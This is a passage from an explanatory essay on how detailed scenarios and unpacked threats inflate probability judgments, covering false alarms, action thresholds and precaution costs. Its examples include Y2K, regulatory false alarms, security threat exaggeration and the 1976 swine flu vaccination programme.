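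Adding detail to a single story makes it less probable, but unpacking a threat, or listing all the ways it could happen, should leave the estimate unchanged. Poisoning by someone on a complete list of possible poisoners is exactly as probable as poisoning of any kind.

In support theory, each description has a degree of support, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

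s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose someone has broken into the reservoir site, and the culprit must be a saboteur, a vandal or a metal thief. Suppose each has a support of 1 when named, but any two have a combined support of only 1.2 when grouped as "someone else". A person asked how likely sabotage is will then answer 1/2.2, or 45%. People asked about vandals and thieves will also answer 45%, so the three answers add up to 136%, even though only one of the three can be the culprit.

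Physicians made this error when judging a patient's prospects. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv a description of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of just one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
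| He lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The total shows that some estimates were too high, but not which ones. Redelmeier and colleagues compared the estimates with published figures and found that all four groups had overestimated. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to think the researchers had picked theirs because it was likely.

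The error disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students put the same patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and other students put his chance of dying there at 21%, a total of 99%. People therefore overestimate a possibility when someone spells it out but leaves the alternatives vague, not whenever someone asks about it.

"Poisoned" and "not poisoned" are the only two possibilities, so a board's estimates for them should add up to about 100%. But a consultant can easily unpack poisoning into culprits and methods, whereas "nothing happens" usually isn't broken down. According to *Support Theory*, unpacking poisoning raises its judged probability, while unpacking the harmless alternative lowers it. The board could restore some balance by listing the harmless reasons why a dismissed man might still have his keys. He may have forgotten them, lost them,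 or moved away before anyone asked for them.

Evidence that fits several possibilities makes the problem worse. *Support Theory* and Koehler, Brenner and Tversky's *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* both report that the total of people's estimates for a full set of rival possibilities exceeds 100% by more when the evidence is compatible with those possibilities. If three dismissed employees all had grievances, each may look more suspicious when the company considers him alone, although having a grievance doesn't distinguish him from the other two.

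Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description ended by mentioning sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it mentioned sinusitis and four more serious conditions, 32% did. Both versions contained the same facts about the patient. This is unusually direct evidence that the way a case is described can affect whether people take a precaution, but it doesn't show that the extra scans were a waste. The longer list may have reminded some students of a disease they should have considered.

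### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Real scenarios combine unpacking with storytelling. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how such scenarios affect political experts as part of a forecasting project that lasted almost 20 years. He reported the project in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes' forecasts had better calibration and discrimination.

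In one exercise, around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, the experts estimated the chance that Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%. They then considered more specific futures, which combined separatist election results, referendum outcomes, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness. According to Collins, these probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes. *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan about the same research, adds that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected.

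The foxes' willingness to take each future seriously, usually a strength, seems to have worked against them. Experts on Canada could presumably supply convincing details for more of the futures. Hedgehogs dismissed many of them as silly. Tetlock's explanation, which Caplan quotes, is that vivid images and plausible plots make it hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind.

Consultants commonly finish such an exercise by asking people to adjust their figures until they add up to 100%. Foxes who did this did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. An invented example shows how this can happen. An expert first gives a united Canada 80% and a break-up 20%. After she imagines several kinds of break-up, her estimates for them total 78%, but she still gives a united Canada 80%, so the sum is 158%. If she scales everything down in proportion,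 a united Canada gets 51% and a break-up gets 49%. Her figures now add up, but her estimate of a break-up has more than doubled without any new evidence.

Canada stayed together, so any exercise that raised the experts' estimates of a break-up would make their forecasts look less accurate. If Tetlock had chosen a country that broke up, the same exercise might have improved their forecasts. But the experts' probabilities for rival outcomes added up to 158%, which is an error whichever outcome occurs.

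### When several scenarios compete

Planners often use scenarios to make people less sure of what will happen. If a company expects the oil price to stay where it is, one good story about a shortage and another about a glut may persuade its managers that they don't know. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker argued that scenarios do this by using one bias to counter another. People who ignore unfamiliar futures forecast too narrow a range of outcomes, and the conjunction fallacy makes such futures easier to believe when they are described in detailed stories. If he is right, scenarios reduce overconfidence partly by making each story seem more likely than it is.

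In two experiments, Schoemaker tested how using scenarios affects confidence. Business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares after using scenarios, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Schoemaker did not have a control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they had thought about the question for longer.

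In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made participants more confident in their forecasts than the control group, who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were just as confident as those who read one. The number and type of scenarios did affect participants' subjective uncertainty, which Kuhn and Sniezek treated as distinct from confidence.

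The distinction helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree. A confidence rating measures how sure people feel, while a range shows which answers they still consider possible. Someone who has read about both a shortage and a glut may feel better informed and also give a wider range. A planner who asks board members only how confident they are could therefore miss a useful change in their estimates, or mistake their feeling of being informed for accuracy.

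Phadnis and colleagues studied experts, rather than students, at planning workshops for American freight transport. The experts evaluated real investments over a 30-year horizon, first without scenarios, then in one scenario, and finally after hearing how the investments fared in all of them. At a state transport department, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of 343 judgements. But they called 158 judgements "highly certain" before the workshop and 157 after it. At a port, where the researchers measured confidence on a finer scale, average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814.

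After working with a single scenario, experts became more favourable to investments that were useful in it and less favourable to those that weren't. Likewise, an expert who spends a morning working through a scenario full of sabotage might come to favour stronger locks. The transport experts were no keener to spend overall after hearing about all the scenarios. They recommended investing in 80% of the judgements before the workshop and 73% after it. This study had no control group either, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. The experts were also advising on spending rather than paying for anything.

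These studies suggest that people become more confident when everything they learn fits one account and nobody makes them consider the other side. They become less confident when they learn conflicting facts. Considering rival scenarios can widen the ranges people estimate, but it doesn't reliably make them feel less confident.

The scenarios also have to differ in the outcome being estimated. A consultant could give the water company three stories, in which a former employee, a contractor and a stranger each poison the reservoir. These differ only in who does it. They are likely to raise the board's estimate of poisoning, as unpacking does, and the board may feel that it has considered several possibilities. It would also need a scenario in which nobody poisons the water, such as an ordinary year in which a former employee finds his old keys in a drawer and posts them back.

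## False alarms and unnecessary precautions

A planner who believes a threat story too readily does no damage until they act on it. Even then, guarding against a false threat isn't always a waste. Anyone who wants to catch nearly every real threat has to respond to many false ones, so frequent false alarms don't prove that a planner is gullible.

### The four outcomes of a warning

An alarm can go off or stay silent, and a threat can be present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes. When there is a threat, an alarm is called a hit and silence is called a miss. When there is no threat, an alarm is called a false alarm and silence is called a correct rejection.

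Suppose a police unit screens 100,000 reports of odd behaviour near reservoirs, and 100 of them concern real plots. The unit flags 95% of the reports about real plots and only 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Real plot | No plot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hits | 1,998 false alarms | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 misses | 97,902 correct rejections | 97,907 |

Only about one alarm in 22 is real. The unit rarely raises an alarm about a harmless report, but it sees 999 harmless reports for every real plot. Most of its alarms would be real only if it flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless reports, which is roughly the base rate of real plots.

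The unit is much more reliable when it doesn't raise the alarm, since only 5 of the 97,907 reports it sets aside describe real plots. But this is mostly because plots are rare. A unit that never raised the alarm would still be wrong about only one report in 1,000.

A second check removes most of the false alarms. If another team examines the 2,093 alarms independently and has the same error rates, it flags about 90 real plots and 40 harmless reports as threats, so 69% of the remaining alarms are real. But the number of missed plots rises from 5 to about 10.

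Suppose the unit starts treating a coherent story as a reason for alarm. It now flags 98% of the real plots and 10% of the harmless reports, so it catches 3 more plots and raises 7,992 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. However, Nesse (2018) explains in *The smoke detector principle* that information that separates real danger more clearly from noise can reduce false alarms without making anyone less safe.

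### Four meanings of "unnecessary"

Suppose the water company buys its $2 million measure because it fears a dismissed employee will poison the reservoir, and nobody does. People might then call the measure unnecessary for any of four reasons.

- **The threat never existed.** The man had forgotten to return his keys and had no plan.
- **The threat existed but did not strike.** He had a plan but gave it up when he found a better job.
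- **The threat was real but the measure was out of proportion.** Changing one lock would have stopped him.
- **The measure worked and left no trace.** He tried his key one night, found that it no longer fitted, and went home.

The water stays clean in every case, so the board can't tell from the result which case is true. Even if it knew, whether the company chose badly would depend on the evidence the company had at the time. The company may have been right to take precautions even if the man turned out to have no plan. If he really did try his key, the precautions may still have been a mistake, provided the evidence had made that far too unlikely to justify their price.

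### The year 2000 problem

People still disagree about which of these meanings fits the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Thomas (2017) explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that storing two digits was sensible in the 1960s, when storage was expensive, and that programmers didn't expect their work to last until the end of the century. In 1992, a 104-year-old American was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was stored as "88".

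By the late 1990s, people feared that the Y2K bug would cause power cuts, lost bank records and plane crashes. Newsday reported that most estimates put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion from the federal government. Then 1 January 2000 passed with little visible disruption, and many people concluded that the threat had never existed.

Tests and failures before that date suggest otherwise. In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. An aluminium plant had already shut down on the last day of 1996 because its software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its staff heard about the fault in time and overrode it. Thomas, who reports these cases, had sold remedies for the problem as head of international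 Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, but the faults are still hard to dismiss.

The economist John Quiggin was sceptical at the time. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, he accepts that organisations had to repair critical systems that depended on exact dates. For most other systems, he thinks the best policy was "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only once they appear. His main evidence is that small businesses, schools and countries that had done little fared about as well as everyone else. Western governments had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Russia, but neither country suffered the expected disruption.

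One reply to this argument, published in The Conversation, is that suppliers had distributed software patches worldwide, so people who did nothing benefited from the work of those who prepared. This could explain why an unprepared office with standard software had no trouble. It's less convincing for programs a company had written for itself, because nobody else would have patched them.

In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000) compares Y2K spending to fire insurance. He thinks the press invented the predictions of plane crashes, while the real risk was a large number of mundane failures in business systems, many of which did happen. A quiet New Year therefore doesn't prove that the money was wasted, though some people did overspend. Thomas himself reports that suppliers pushed customers into needless upgrades, sometimes by refusing to certify equipment that contained no clock.

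Tests at the food company Kraft show why it was so hard to spend the right amount on precautions. Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Only 4% of those, or about three, had a fault. The rest posed no threat, but Kraft could not identify them without checking. If each check had cost $500, an invented figure, Kraft would have spent about $139,000 for every fault it found. That would have been well worth it if a fault could stop a production line for a week, but not if staff could correct it in an afternoon.

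The most alarming version of the Y2K story was also coherent. Microchips are in almost every device, many chips contain clocks, and the clocks would all reach 2000 together, so everything might fail at once. The story left out how few devices needed to know the date. Quiggin recalls that people checked fax machines and microwave ovens.

We can't tell how much of the money was wasted, because governments hardly tried to find out. According to Quiggin, the Australian Senate produced a five-page report on spending of $12 billion, and almost no peer-reviewed research compared the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

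### The action threshold

A planner can work out in advance how probable a harm has to be before a measure is worth its cost. Let p be the yearly probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, C the yearly cost of the measure, and e the share of the loss that the measure prevents. Without the measure, the average yearly loss is pL. With it, the planner pays C and still loses p(1 − e)L on average. The two choices cost the same when

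pL = C + p(1 − e)L.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves peL = C, so the measure is worth buying when

p > C / (eL).

The action threshold is therefore the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would prevent. For the water company, that is $2 million divided by $400 million, or 0.5% a year.

| Yearly probability of poisoning | Average loss prevented | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
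| 0.1% | $0.4 million | $2 million | $1.6 million lost |
| 0.5% | $2 million | $2 million | Even |
| 1% | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million gained |

If the right figure is 0.1% and a good story has raised the board's estimate to 1%, the board expects to gain $2 million a year but loses $1.6 million.

The calculation treats a dollar lost in a disaster as equal to a dollar spent on locks. A company that would go bankrupt after a $500 million loss might reasonably give more weight to the dollar lost. If its owners value preventing the damage at $1 billion rather than $400 million, the threshold falls to 0.2%, but a probability of 0.1% would still be too low to justify the measure.

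Regulators often can't estimate the probabilities well enough to use such a formula. According to a National Academies text, Page argued in 1978 that when the possible environmental harm from an activity is many times greater than its benefit, regulators may need only "at least a reasonable doubt" about its safety before they act. They shouldn't have to wait until harm is more likely than not. This sets a low threshold for action without calculating it exactly.

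### Why many false alarms can be worth having

Nesse, who studies evolution and medicine, uses the same reasoning to explain why people panic, cough and vomit when they are in no danger. For example, someone might hear a noise that could be a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and failing to run from a lion does as much harm as losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they make toast as long as it also goes off in a fire.

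He concludes that 99% of the responses will be false alarms. This figure applies only to noises with exactly a 1% chance of coming from a lion. People also run from noises that are more likely to come from one. If equal numbers of noises have a 1%, a 10% and a 50% chance, about 80% of the responses are false alarms. The same reasoning applies to the water company. If the yearly probability of poisoning is just above 0.5%, the company should buy the measure, even though it will pay for it in nearly 200 years without an attack for each year with one.

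Nesse assumes that the response takes few resources and gives complete protection. That may be true of running from a noise, but it isn't true of invading a country. The principle also depends on how dangerous the world is now. *Evolutionary psychiatry* points out that people today face much less risk than their ancestors did, so defences that suited the ancestors now produce many needless alarms. A planner could make a similar mistake by never revising an estimate that was reasonable just after an attack.

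The smoke detector principle is a reason to act on a low probability, but not to believe the probability is higher. The formula already accounts for the consequences of poisoned water, because a large L lowers the threshold for acting. If the board also raises its estimate from 0.1% to 1% out of horror at those consequences, it counts them twice.

Ignoring alarms because most are false would be equally wrong. Doctors can usually suppress a cough safely, for example, but Nesse warns that suppressing one too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

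### The one percent doctrine

Under the one percent doctrine, national security officials treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. The smoke detector principle can also justify acting on a 1% chance, but without treating it as 100%. Either would lead the water company to the right decision about a 1% threat, which is above its threshold, but the doctrine could also lead it to overspend. At 1%, the company should pay no more than $4 million a year for the measure. If it treated poisoning as certain, it would be willing to pay up to $400 million.

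The doctrine also uses the same probability threshold for every precaution, regardless of cost. A $20,000 repair that would prevent $400 million of damage is worth making even if the probability of that damage is only 0.005%, but a $40 million treatment plant that would prevent the same damage is worth building only if the probability is above 10%.

Another problem appears when several threats compete for one budget. Suppose the company has $2 million to spend this year. It can guard against a 1% chance of a poisoning that would cause $400 million of damage, or it can replace an old water main that has a 20% chance of bursting and causing $50 million of damage. Guarding against the poisoning saves $4 million on average, and replacing the main saves $10 million. A board that treats both threats as certain compares $400 million with $50 million and chooses the measure against poisoning, so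 it gives up $6 million in average savings. According to the National Academies, policies that prefer false alarms to misses are protective only if money is not limited, acting on them takes nothing away from other uses, and removing the suspected hazard creates no serious new one.

Precautions often create new hazards. The American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, for example, led to some deaths. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, describes a case that American regulators handled better. Nitrites in cured meat can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer, but they also stop the growth of the bacteria that cause botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Regulators considered banning nitrites in the late 1970s but decided against it. In 1978 they required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin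 C or a similar substance to block the formation of nitrosamines. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines.

A planner can include such harm by adding it to the cost of the measure. If new locks would delay emergency repairs and cause an average of $1 million of damage a year, the water company's threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.75%. The one percent doctrine doesn't allow for this adjustment. If there is a 1% chance that old locks will let in a saboteur and a 1% chance that new locks will keep an engineer from a valve during a flood, a board following the doctrine would treat both disasters as certain and have no way to choose between the locks.

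Montgomery and Nelson take a military example from Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, an American research organisation, assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although one was very unlikely. Planners who expect a surprise attack want weapons they can launch at once, and keeping weapons ready to launch makes an accidental war more likely.

### Probability neglect

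The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for the tendency of frightened people to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson expect frightening scenarios about AI to have this effect on policymakers.

A board that trusts a coherent story too much buys a wasteful precaution because it overestimates the probability of the threat. Probability neglect can lead to the same purchase, since a frightened board may buy the precaution even when its estimate is 0.1%. A better estimate should change the first board's mind, but the frightened board would ignore it.

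An adviser could find out which problem a board has by asking how much it would pay for the measure if the probability were 0.1%, and how much if it were 1%. The second amount should be about ten times the first. If the two are nearly equal, the board is ignoring the probability. The one percent doctrine makes this probability neglect official policy for every threat with a probability above 1%.

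### How common are false alarms in regulation?

Critics of precautionary regulation often claim that it leads governments to restrict harmless activities. Hansen and Tickner tried to check this by collecting 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They built on an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

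They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if it met two conditions. First, the authorities had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban or a warning label. Second, later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took this phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67 to 95% confidence. Only four cases qualified.

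| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is not yet conclusive | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Regulatory false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

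Besides saccharin and the swine flu programme, the false alarms were the United States' slow approval of food irradiation and its response to a corn disease. In 1971, after the disease had ruined much of the previous crop, the Department of Agriculture decided that the country should plant extra corn. The disease came back but did less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Even some of these four may have been reasonable decisions. American regulators required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the cancer in rats does not seem to operate in humans. Hansen and Tickner think the label was justified because nobody could have known this at the time. If they are right, the label was not an unnecessary mitigation in the sense used here, even though the threat to humans was absent.

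The small number also depends on how strict the second condition is. If all 32 cases with inconclusive evidence turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on all of them, the total would be 36 of 88, or 41%, instead of 5%. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also objects to the "real" category. He argues that Hansen and Tickner treated deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes, so they could have labelled a risk real even if it did not exist. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their finding that false alarms were few.

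In 1998, the authorities in Sydney told residents to boil their water after laboratories reported huge numbers of the parasite *Cryptosporidium* in a drinking water supply that served 3 million people. The episode cost several million dollars. No increase in illness followed, and experts still disagreed years later about whether the laboratories had made a mistake. Hansen and Tickner class the contamination as a real risk. The warning was a false alarm if the laboratories were wrong, but if they were right, the threat could have been real without causing more illness.

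Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are much rarer than misses, but their evidence can't support that comparison. The environment agency's first volume on early warnings contained only misses, and Hansen and Tickner examined only alleged false alarms, so neither collection is a fair sample of the warnings that regulators receive. The review does show that critics have often used the term "false alarm" for risks that were real or unresolved, such as global warming and damage to the ozone layer.

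### Do governments exaggerate security threats?

In an address to the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the political scientist John Mueller claimed that every foreign policy threat that people had come to accept as significant in recent decades had been exaggerated. He thinks officials tend to treat an alarming event as the start of a pattern without considering that it may be an exception.

Mueller's first major example is North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Many American leaders thought it was part of a Soviet master plan, and some military chiefs believed it was a feint before an attack on Europe. The United States quadrupled its defence budget. Mueller cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who notes that the Soviet archives have not revealed any serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. This is better evidence of a false alarm than the absence of an attack,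 because it bears on Soviet leaders' intentions. It isn't conclusive, since they might have made different plans if the West had been weaker.

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials expected many more. The head of the FBI told President Bush that there were 331 potential al-Qaeda operatives in the country, and by 2002 intelligence sources were telling reporters there were between 2,000 and 5,000. Investigators have found hardly any. Deterrence can't easily explain this, because even if new security measures discouraged thousands of trained operatives from attacking, investigators should still have found more of them.

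Mueller also describes the Threat Matrix, a daily list of possible threats that officials used to brief the president. One entry reported a threat from the Philippines to attack the United States unless someone paid blackmail money. It came from an email that demanded an absurdly large sum and ended with a cartoon villain's laugh. The FBI traced the writer, and the local police visited his parents. Because the entry left out the laugh but included an actor, a motive and a planned attack, it read as a coherent threat.

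Mueller estimates that the American government has followed up more than 10 million tips since 2001, and that at most one in 10,000 was real. The effort could still be worthwhile. If each check cost $1,000, an invented figure, the government would spend $10 million for each real threat it found, which would be a good price for preventing a major attack. His argument is stronger against measures that cost far more than a phone call or a visit, such as a permanently larger defence budget.

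Mueller admits that planners can also underestimate threats, as many did with Hitler and with Japan before the Second World War. He suspects that memories of those failures encouraged later exaggeration. His sample is also biased, because he examines only accepted threats, which leaves out those that officials dismissed.

Mueller may disagree with Hansen and Tickner less than he seems to. He calls a threat exaggerated if the response was out of proportion, while they count a false alarm only if the suspected risk was absent. Warnings in the two fields also face different scrutiny. A company whose product a regulator wants to ban has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the evidence, and often the money to do so. Few people have a similar reason to challenge a warning about terrorists, and much of the evidence is secret. An official who removes an entry from the Threat Matrix may have to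 explain the decision to Congress after the next attack, but is unlikely to be questioned for leaving it in.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

If people stop listening to warnings after several false alarms, each false alarm does more than immediate harm. This effect is called warning fatigue, or the boy who cried wolf. Real cases provide evidence both for and against it.

In May 2000, contaminated drinking water killed seven people and made more than 2,000 ill in Walkerton, a town in Ontario. For years, tests of the treated water had found bacteria that are a sign of poor disinfection, but neither the operators nor the regulators had fixed the problem. Most such test results don't lead to an outbreak, so the operators may have learned from experience to ignore them. The results were false alarms about immediate illness, but they correctly indicated that the disinfection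 was inadequate. A judicial inquiry also found misconduct by the operators and serious failures by the regulators, so it's hard to say how much warning fatigue contributed.

Thousands of warnings in the Threat Matrix came to nothing, yet Mueller quotes one official after another who became more frightened by reading it. Former CIA director George Tenet said that nobody could read what crossed his desk each day without being "scared to death". Some officials took the lack of firm evidence as a sign that the enemy was well hidden, much as CIA analysts had done with Iraq's mobile laboratories.

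The two groups differed in several ways that could explain this. The water operators saw routine test results and faced no obvious consequences for ignoring them. The officials read about possible massacres, had recently lived through one, and expected to be blamed if they missed another. Nobody compared similar people who had received different numbers of false alarms, so neither case can show which difference mattered.

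A false alarm may also weaken trust in warnings about other subjects. The Conversation complains that people who deny climate change or oppose vaccination often cite Y2K as proof that experts are unreliable. If the repairs prevented serious failures, as The Conversation says, a successful precaution has damaged experts' reputation in the same way a false alarm would. But these people may already have distrusted experts and found Y2K a convenient example.

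A planner who issues public warnings can include this effect in the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a warning to boil water would prevent $100 million of harm if everyone obeyed it, and each false alarm lowers the share of people who obey the next warning by two percentage points. Each false alarm then adds $2 million to the harm from the next real emergency. If false alarms instead make people more vigilant, as they seem to have done with the readers of the Threat Matrix, this cost disappears, but the planner may face frightened people who demand protection from everything.

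## Two vaccination programmes: swine flu in 1976 and smallpox in 2002–2003

The American government has twice vaccinated people against an epidemic that never came. In 1976 it tried to protect the whole population against swine flu, and in 2003 it offered smallpox vaccine to health workers in case terrorists released the virus. Both times, officials heard a frightening story, spent public money and exposed healthy people to side effects. The two programmes therefore include every step in the suspected chain from story to harm, which the experiments tested only in parts. But officials may also spend money out of sound caution or fear of blame, so the story caused their decisions only if they would have chosen differently without it.

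We know an unusual amount about the first decision. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, and the physician Harvey Fineberg reconstructed it from files and interviews at the request of Joseph Califano, the health secretary who inherited the programme.

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began catching respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) laboratory found that he and three others had swine flu. Experts believed that a virus of this kind had caused much of the human influenza in the 1920s but had since infected only pigs.

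There were good reasons to worry. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits, so it could pass from person to person. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), written by two men who had helped to run the programme, puts the number infected at more than 200. Hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies against the virus. Experts also thought that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults.

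Other evidence was more reassuring. By March, investigators knew of only thirteen men who had fallen ill, and they had found no other human outbreak anywhere in the world. At Fort Dix itself, an ordinary strain of influenza had crowded out the new one. The single death was weak evidence that the virus was dangerous, because the recruit, as Fineberg recalled to WNYC Studios, had left his sickbed for a forced march.

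### Why a pandemic seemed due

Influenza specialists were alarmed but not surprised. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected, thought pandemics came every eleven years. He pointed to 1946, 1957 and 1968, which made the next one due in 1979. The *New York Times* published his article just as the CDC identified the virus.

Two doctors proposed a second theory, that influenza viruses have only a few possible forms, which return once enough people have grown up without immunity to them. The virus of 1957 seemed to resemble that of 1889, 68 years earlier, and the virus of 1968 that of 1898, 70 years earlier. Adding these intervals to 1918 gives 1986 to 1988. The doctors expected a swine-like virus between 1985 and 1991.

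Together, the theories made a coherent story in which a pandemic was due, swine flu was the next virus in line, and it had now appeared at Fort Dix. But neither theory predicted a pandemic in 1976. Kilbourne's cycle was also based on only two intervals. Neustadt and Fineberg treat only the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 as ones whose spread was properly recorded, and those were 39 and 11 years apart.

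Reuel Stallones, the dean of a school of public health in Texas, made the simpler argument that a pandemic had followed whenever scientists had found a new strain before. That record may overstate the base rate, because a strain that infected a few hundred people and then died out could easily have escaped notice. Suppose that three new strains had caused pandemics and another 27 had disappeared unidentified. Only 10% of new strains would then have led to a pandemic, but the rate calculated from the records would be 100%.

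### The probabilities nobody asked for

On 10 March, a committee of outside experts met to advise the CDC on vaccines. Most members thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, though Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not discuss these figures at the meeting, but gave them to Neustadt and Fineberg more than a year later. By then they knew that no pandemic had come, so they may have remembered being more doubtful than they had been.

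The committee agreed that a pandemic was possible. As its advice moved up through the government, some of the wording became much stronger.

| March 1976 | Who | What they said or thought about an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most committee members, privately | A chance of 2% to 20% |
| 13 | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memorandum | A "strong possibility" |
| 15 | James Dickson, a senior health official, when the health secretary asked for the probability | "Unknown" |
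| 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 | President Gerald Ford, in public | A "very real possibility" |

Mathews apparently reached a million by doubling the deaths of 1918 because the population had doubled. He treated a possible pandemic as certain and assumed it would be as deadly as the worst on record. These are separate claims, so the conjunction rule applies. If there was a 2% chance of a pandemic, and a 2% chance that such a pandemic would be as severe as 1918, the chance of both was 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Doctors in 1976 could also use antibiotics against the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many victims in 1918.

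Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, refused to give Ford a probability except once, when he offered "one to 99". This could mean a 1% chance or anything from 1% to 99%. Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give numbers because they thought it unprofessional to present a personal judgement as if it were a scientific result.

Their refusal also made it hard to change course. By late June, nobody had found another outbreak, even in the southern hemisphere, where the influenza season was approaching its peak. Suppose an official had started with a 10% probability of a pandemic and thought that, if one was coming, there was a 70% chance that someone would have found another outbreak by then. Bayes' rule would have lowered his estimate to about 3%. But Ford had heard only that a pandemic was possible, and that was still true in June.

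### Making the vaccine without using it

Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, suggested that the government should have the vaccine made but store it unless the disease spread. He didn't want to put foreign material into 200 million people without a clear need. He also asked how far the disease and the preparations would have to go before the government switched between storing the vaccine and giving it. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question.

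Sencer's staff had already rejected storing the vaccine because they thought air travellers would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop after vaccination, but people fall ill within days of infection. Sencer therefore asked the government to decide on manufacture and mass vaccination together, within two weeks. Only the decision on manufacture was that urgent, because the companies had to order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg think he should have separated the two decisions.

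When Ford consulted a group of scientists on 24 March, they all raised their hands in favour of the programme. Alexander was not in the group. One of the scientists later regretted not telling the president to delay vaccination until the threat proved real.

Albert Sabin, who had developed one of the polio vaccines, supported the programme at first but had changed his mind by June. He wanted to store the vaccine and train volunteers who could vaccinate everyone in an area within a day or two. CDC officials replied that most local programmes would need two to three months, and that a pandemic could spread across the country in less than two months. The CDC staff study had assumed, among other things, that emergency clinics would close on Sundays.

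The later campaign gives the CDC's objection some support. In one of its busiest weeks, clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate would have needed about 23 weeks to reach 150 million. But people had little reason to hurry when nobody around them had swine flu. Some state officials who doubted the threat said they could have vaccinated everyone within two months if the disease had returned.

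Storing the vaccine would have saved at most $34 million of Sencer's estimated $134 million, because the other $100 million was for the vaccine itself. The larger benefit would have been sparing people the injection and its side effects if no pandemic came.

### The vaccination campaign

Vaccination began on 1 October, about three months late, partly because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who then refused to bottle the vaccine. Congress solved this by passing a law in August. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that the bill would have stalled without the alarm over an outbreak in Philadelphia of Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that turned out to be unrelated to influenza.

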